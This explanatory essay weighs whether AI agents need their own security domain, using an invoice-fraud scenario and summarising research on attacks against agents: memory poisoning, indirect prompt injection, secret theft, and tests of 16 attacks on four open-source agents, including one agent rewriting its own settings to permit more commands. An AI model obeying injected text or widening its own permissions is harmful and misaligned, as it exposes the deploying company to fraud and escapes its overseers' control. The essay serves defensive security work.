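Requiring the accounts-payable agent to pay only the account number on file would keep the money from reaching the outsider. A real supplier could still invoice for goods it never delivered, and the agent would pay if the amount matched an open order. Labels would correctly show that the claim of delivery came from the supplier, but to check the claim, the company needs a record from someone with no stake in the payment, such as its own warehouse.

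Labels can also be wrong from the start. FIDES and CaMeL treat the user, the planner and the tools as trusted, so they do not defend against a poisoned tool description. If a clerk pastes a paragraph from a supplier's e-mail into a request, the pasted text gets the same level of trust as the clerk. The planted passage in the onboarding pack could also be trusted if the software labels everything employees upload as company policy.

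## Whether agents need a security domain of their own

It isn't obvious who at the accounts-payable company should decide whether the software should trust an uploaded onboarding pack. The developers wrote the labelling code, the finance department owns the payment rules, and the security team may not know that the knowledge base affects payments. One remedy would be to treat agents as a security domain, meaning a distinct body of threats, controls, tests and responsibilities within the organisation's security programme. (Network engineers use "domain" differently, for a walled-off part of a network.) Opponents reply that agents are software, and that the teams who already protect software should protect agents too.

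### What the domain would contain

For this company, the domain would have seven parts. The owners below are suggestions, and a small company would give several of these jobs to one person.

| Part | Owner | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents and the text they trust | IT platform team | Register of software and servers |
| Threat model for each source of text | Application security team | Threat model for each interface |
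| Integrity rules for memory | The agent's developers | Write permissions on a database |
| Policies on actions | Finance writes them, the identity team enforces them | Authorisation rules and payment limits |
| Adaptive tests | Red team (staff who attack the company's own systems) | Penetration tests |
| Traces that link an action to the text behind it | Security operations | Audit logs |
| Procedure for removing poisoned memory | Incident response team | Malware removal and backups |

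The inventory has to list text sources as well as software. The entry for the accounts-payable agent would name its model, tools and permissions, and every source that feeds its context window. It would also record who can write to each source and what the agent may take from it. For example, a supplier's e-mail may provide an invoice number and an amount, but never the account to pay. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping registries of agents and third-party components, and regularly checking the agent registry against the agents actually running. A register of text sources would extend the same idea.

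In a threat model organised by text source, the analyst identifies who could write hostile text in each source, when the agent would read it, what the agent could then do, and which control outside the model would stop it. The agencies also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering, because agents' failures often arise from interactions between components that each work correctly. The analyst starts with a loss the organisation wants to prevent and works back to the actions that could cause it. Here the loss is money paid to a stranger, and the dangerous action is a payment instruction with an account number not on file. The analyst can identify that action without predicting what an attacker will write.

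The integrity rules state what the agent may save, from which sources and for how long. The developers can write most of them, but finance has to decide which facts, such as bank details, should never come from memory. Finance should also write the payment policy, since it is a business decision. The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need human approval.

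A trace would record each tool call, the policy's decision on it, and the passages and memories in the context window. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep simple log files that a malicious tool can overwrite. They recommend keeping the log in append-only storage that only the software around the model can write to. Traces can also contain confidential text, so the company has to limit who can read them.

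The procedure for removing a poisoned memory depends on these traces. Suppose the company discovers in June that the agent saved a false account number in March:

1. The response team stops the agent from saving memories and sending payment instructions, and keeps a copy of its memory as evidence.
2. The team uses the trace to find the message that the false memory came from.
3. It finds everything the agent saved while that message, or a note derived from it, was in the context window.
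4. It quarantines those entries and rebuilds the search index so that the agent can no longer retrieve them.
5. It lists every action that the agent took with any of those entries in its context, and treasury checks the payments.
6. It reruns the affected tasks several times on a test copy to see whether the false number still appears.
7. The developers correct the rule that let the memory in, and the team turns the agent back on.

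The third step, which catches the copies the agent made of the false memory, is the main difference from restoring a backup. The company can only guess its way through the second, third and fifth steps unless it was already recording traces in March. The agencies recommend testing the procedures for handling a compromised agent in advance, and being able to return the agent to an earlier, known-good state.

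### The case for a separate domain

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that leading AI developers set up. Its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes a new class of security challenges that "existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed to address". The brief divides an agent into layers. The model and the harness, the software that manages its prompts, memory and tool calls, fail in probabilistic ways that are hard to predict. Conventional controls are well suited to the environment where the agent runs and the tools it can reach. On this account, a new domain would mainly have to cover the model and the harness.

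Those layers contain assets that existing registers tend to leave out. A server has an owner and a software package has a version number, but a sentence in an agent's memory usually has neither. Companies may not know about the agents themselves either. OWASP is a non-profit best known for its ranking of web-application risks. In its announcement of a list of agent risks (OWASP, 2025), Keren Katz claimed that agents often run in companies that don't know about them, but the announcement gives no figures to support this claim. Katz helped lead work on the list and works for the security company Tenable.

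The strongest argument for a separate domain is probably that agents require a different kind of testing. A penetration test of a web application produces a list of flaws, and a retest shows whether the developers have fixed them. But a test of an agent produces attack success rates, which depend on the attacker's effort and the number of attempts and can change whenever someone updates the model, a tool or the memory. The agencies advise testing agents with different tools, models and levels of autonomy, with and without other agents, and sampling several responses to the same prompt.

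Pirch and colleagues' experiments show how much preparation such tests take. The team ran each agent in a virtual machine and restored it to the same saved state before every attack, so that nothing the agent remembered could affect the next test. The agent's reply was not a reliable record of what it had done, so the researchers attached a monitor to the operating system's kernel to record events such as file writes and network connections. They gave each attack up to three attempts because the model's behaviour varied. An ordinary security team could learn to do this, but it would need time, a test environment and a collection of attacks that it kept up to date. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many agent security problems still have no standard benchmarks or methods for adversarial testing.

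The existing division of work also leaves gaps in responsibility. After the invoice fraud, the teams in charge of the mail gateway, the logins and the firewall could each show that their control had worked. The Forum divides responsibility for agents among model developers, the companies that deploy agents, providers of tools and harnesses, outside services and users. This is a fair description of who controls what, although model developers also benefit from a division that spreads the blame. The division doesn't specify which employees at the accounts-payable company should have noticed that nothing checked the account number.

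The problem grows when several agents work together. In one of the agencies' scenarios, agents that each handled part of a task wrongly approve a payment. The logs are fragmented, and nobody can tell which agent or design decision caused the error. The agencies recommend written policies that define legal accountability and assign ownership of the risk. The head of an agent security domain would be an obvious owner.

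### The case against

The same agencies nonetheless oppose treating AI security as a "separate or standalone discipline". Their May 2026 guidance is often attributed to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats. As organisations build AI into more of their processes, AI risks can no longer be separated from other risks. Using existing frameworks lets an organisation apply proven methods, such as access management and incident response, and govern all of its systems consistently.

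There is also a practical argument against a separate agent team. Existing teams already run the systems that enforce the accounts-payable agent's most dependable protections, which are narrow tokens, a check in the mail tool and a list of permitted connections. A separate team would have to ask them for every change, and it might keep a second inventory that soon stopped matching the first. If an attacker took over a real supplier's mailbox by ordinary phishing and then used it to mislead the agent, each team would investigate only part of the attack.

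Many weaknesses in agents are ordinary software flaws. Pirch and colleagues cite a list of more than 100 vulnerabilities, five of them critical, published for the open-source agent OpenClaw between its release in November 2025 and late April 2026. A company can track and patch these as it does for any other program.

The agencies also acknowledge in the guidance that security tools for agents have gaps, that standards are immature, and that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents. They warn that threat catalogues such as OWASP's 2025 list for language models and MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attack techniques against AI systems, may miss attacks unique to agents. Small changes in wording can change the results of existing evaluations, and the agencies consider it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security with such methods.

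These admissions do not contradict the agencies' position, because setting up a new department would not supply the missing tools or standards. The agencies want organisations to strengthen both conventional and AI-specific practices, and to keep agents to low-risk tasks in the meantime. But someone has to follow new attacks, build the missing tests and decide when a task is no longer low-risk, and the advice to work within an existing framework leaves open who that should be.

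### Eleven attacks and five old principles

If long-established security principles explain the attacks on agents, a new domain might have little to add. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real agents and related tools, including SpAIware and the theft of secrets from Claude Code through name lookups. Most were demonstrations by security researchers. A summary table marks which of five principles each attack violated, and the case descriptions explain why. The two do not quite agree:

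| Principle | What it requires | Attacks marked in the summary table | Attacks according to the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the permissions that the task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Tamper resistance | Nobody can alter the components that enforce security | 2 | 3 |
| Complete mediation | A check on every request | 3 | 4 |
| Secure information flow | Limits on where data goes and what it influences | 11 | 11 |
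| Human weak link | A design that allows for human error | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 24 | 26 |

The description of SpAIware adds least privilege to the principles marked in the table, and the description of an attack on the code editor Cursor adds complete mediation and tamper resistance. For an attack on OpenAI's browsing agent Operator, the table marks the human weak link, but the description does not name it as a violation. These differences are small, but they show that deciding which principles an attack violates is partly a matter of judgement.

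Christodorescu and colleagues, largely the same team, presented the same eleven attacks in the same table in December 2025, so the two papers count as one body of evidence. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the work of Johann Rehberger, an author of the earlier paper. Much of his work concerns data leaks, so the eleven attacks are not a representative sample of what goes wrong with agents.

Every attack violated secure information flow, but this result is less informative than it looks because the descriptions count two different things as violations. In some, a secret leaves the system, and in others, the agent accepts an instruction from an unknown source. Every indirect prompt injection involves accepting such an instruction, so all such attacks would presumably violate the principle.

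The principles do help identify what went wrong, and some of the remedies are simple. Amp, a coding agent, could rewrite its own settings file to allow itself more commands. Making the file read-only for the agent would prevent this. In another attack, a command-line tool printed hidden control codes that took over the user's terminal. Software can remove such codes from the output.

But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes defences in nine of its case descriptions, each with a reservation. For example, Cursor should be able to read only the files it needs, but those can depend on the request. For Operator, the paper recommends sandboxing or information-flow control but says that building such a mechanism for these models is an open problem. This evidence better supports the view that agents lack working implementations of old principles than the view that those principles are enough.

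The researchers also assigned principles to each attack after learning how it worked, and in hindsight almost any breach looks like a failure of least privilege. A stronger test would build agents according to the principles and then attack them. The eleven cases leave out attacks that rely only on false information, like the invoice fraud.

### Four agents compared with an operating system

Pirch and colleagues come closer to such a test. In their version of the operating-system comparison, the model is an untrusted user, the software around it is the kernel, its tools are system calls and its context window is memory. They then tried 16 attacks on four open-source agents to see which operating-system protections the agents had and whether those protections worked. The attacker was either another person with permission to message the agent or someone who wrote a skill the agent had installed.

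The table shows how many attacks succeeded out of those that applied to each agent. Some did not apply because an agent lacked the feature under attack.

| Target of the attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
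| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing worked well where the agents had it. The three sandboxed agents stopped 13 of the 15 attacks in that row, and the other two succeeded because of small mistakes. But NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw, failed 11 of the 16 tests. Its sandbox protects the computer from the agent, but many of the other attacks took place between users or skills inside the sandbox. Two attacks, reading another user's data and getting the agent to message a stranger, worked on all four agents.

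These totals come from tests with an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, and mostly default settings. With GPT-5.5 and little or no rewording of the attacks, the number of successful attacks fell from 16 to five on OpenClaw, but only from seven to six on IronClaw. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model hardly affects a substantial part of the attacks. GPT-5.5 did make a large difference for OpenClaw, though that difference may shrink if someone adapts the attacks to it. IronClaw's remaining weaknesses were mostly in its design, so a better model did not help much.

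Some protections, such as sandboxing and filtering outgoing traffic, can move from operating systems to agents almost unchanged, while others need adapting. For example, an operating system gives each program its own memory, but all four agents put the output of every tool into one shared context. Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a separate context with only the data it needs and defined channels for its input and output. They think that combining the protections already present in the four agents would improve security without any new research.

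These results support arguments both for and against giving agents their own security domain. Existing security teams know how to build much of the missing protection. But separating contexts and tracking who wrote each piece of text are newer tasks that a team used to securing servers would have to learn.

### What OWASP and NIST have produced

Companies that want outside guidance can choose between lists of risks, such as an attacker misusing a tool, and specifications of controls, such as a mail tool that rejects any account number not on file. An auditor can check whether a company has put the specified controls in place.

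OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. The list includes risks such as hijacked behaviour, tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges, and suggests mitigations. Reviewers included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute.

In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers applications built on large language models in general. The new edition draws on thousands of real incidents and on expert opinion. Michael Bargury of Zenity said in the announcement that excessive agency, meaning more tools, permissions or autonomy than an application needs, now ranks third. He considers it the risk on which experts and the incident data agree most clearly.

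At the same time, the project took over the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification meant to extend OWASP's advice to enforcement while an agent runs. The standard is closer to what the accounts-payable company needs than another list of risks, but the announcement reports no tests of it against attacks, so its effect is hard to judge.

NIST's approach starts from SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls, which many organisations already use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes a project to adapt this catalogue to AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay selects controls from the catalogue, modifies them for particular risks, adds guidance and fills in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, the catalogue already requires an inventory of system components, and an overlay for agents could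 require that inventory to include every source of text the agent reads.

A company that uses the catalogue could keep its existing procedures for planning and assessing controls. This would give agents their own rules without a separate discipline, much as the Five Eyes agencies recommend. But the agent overlays do not exist yet. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. In October 2026 it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, in line with the federal switch from "AI" to "SI". At that point, the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still proposed use cases.

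| Document | Risks or controls | Agent part published? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Risks, with mitigations | Yes, December 2025 |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | Risks | Yes, but agents also have their own list |
| Agent Control Standard | Controls on running agents | Yes, announced September 2026 |
| NIST COSIS overlays | Controls | No |
| Five Eyes guidance | Risks and recommended practices | Yes, May 2026 |

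### Who gains from a new category

Security vendors have a commercial interest in treating agents as a new field, because a company that sets up a new security domain usually buys products for it. OWASP announced the Agent Control Standard together with four new corporate sponsors, and the head of one sponsor, WitnessAI, praised the standard in the announcement. The OWASP project also runs a directory of AI security products that lists agentic security as a separate category. When OWASP published its agentic list, the security company HUMAN used its endorsement of the list to promote its own product for governing agents.

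The risks can be real even though vendors have a commercial interest in them. Vendors' researchers found several of the attacks described in earlier sections, and contributors to the agentic list also came from Amazon, Microsoft and Cisco. But a buyer should ask whether a product does anything that the buyer's existing access controls or logging cannot, and whether anyone has tested it against attacks designed to bypass it.

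### Where to put the work

The two sides disagree less than their wording suggests. The Five Eyes agencies recommend most of the seven parts of the domain in some form, and the Frontier Model Forum considers NIST's existing frameworks still relevant to the infrastructure that agents run on. The accounts-payable company would probably do best to leave enforcement with the teams that already run it and make one person responsible for the inventory, the adaptive tests and the traces. That person would also need the authority to stop an agent from going live. A company with hundreds of agents that move money or change software might need a team for this.

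A company can test whether its existing teams are enough by planting a harmless false note in the memory of a test copy of the agent and letting the agent work for a week. The incident response team then has a day to find the note, trace it to its source, remove every copy and list the actions it influenced. If no team can do this, or if several teams each assume another will, the work needs an owner.
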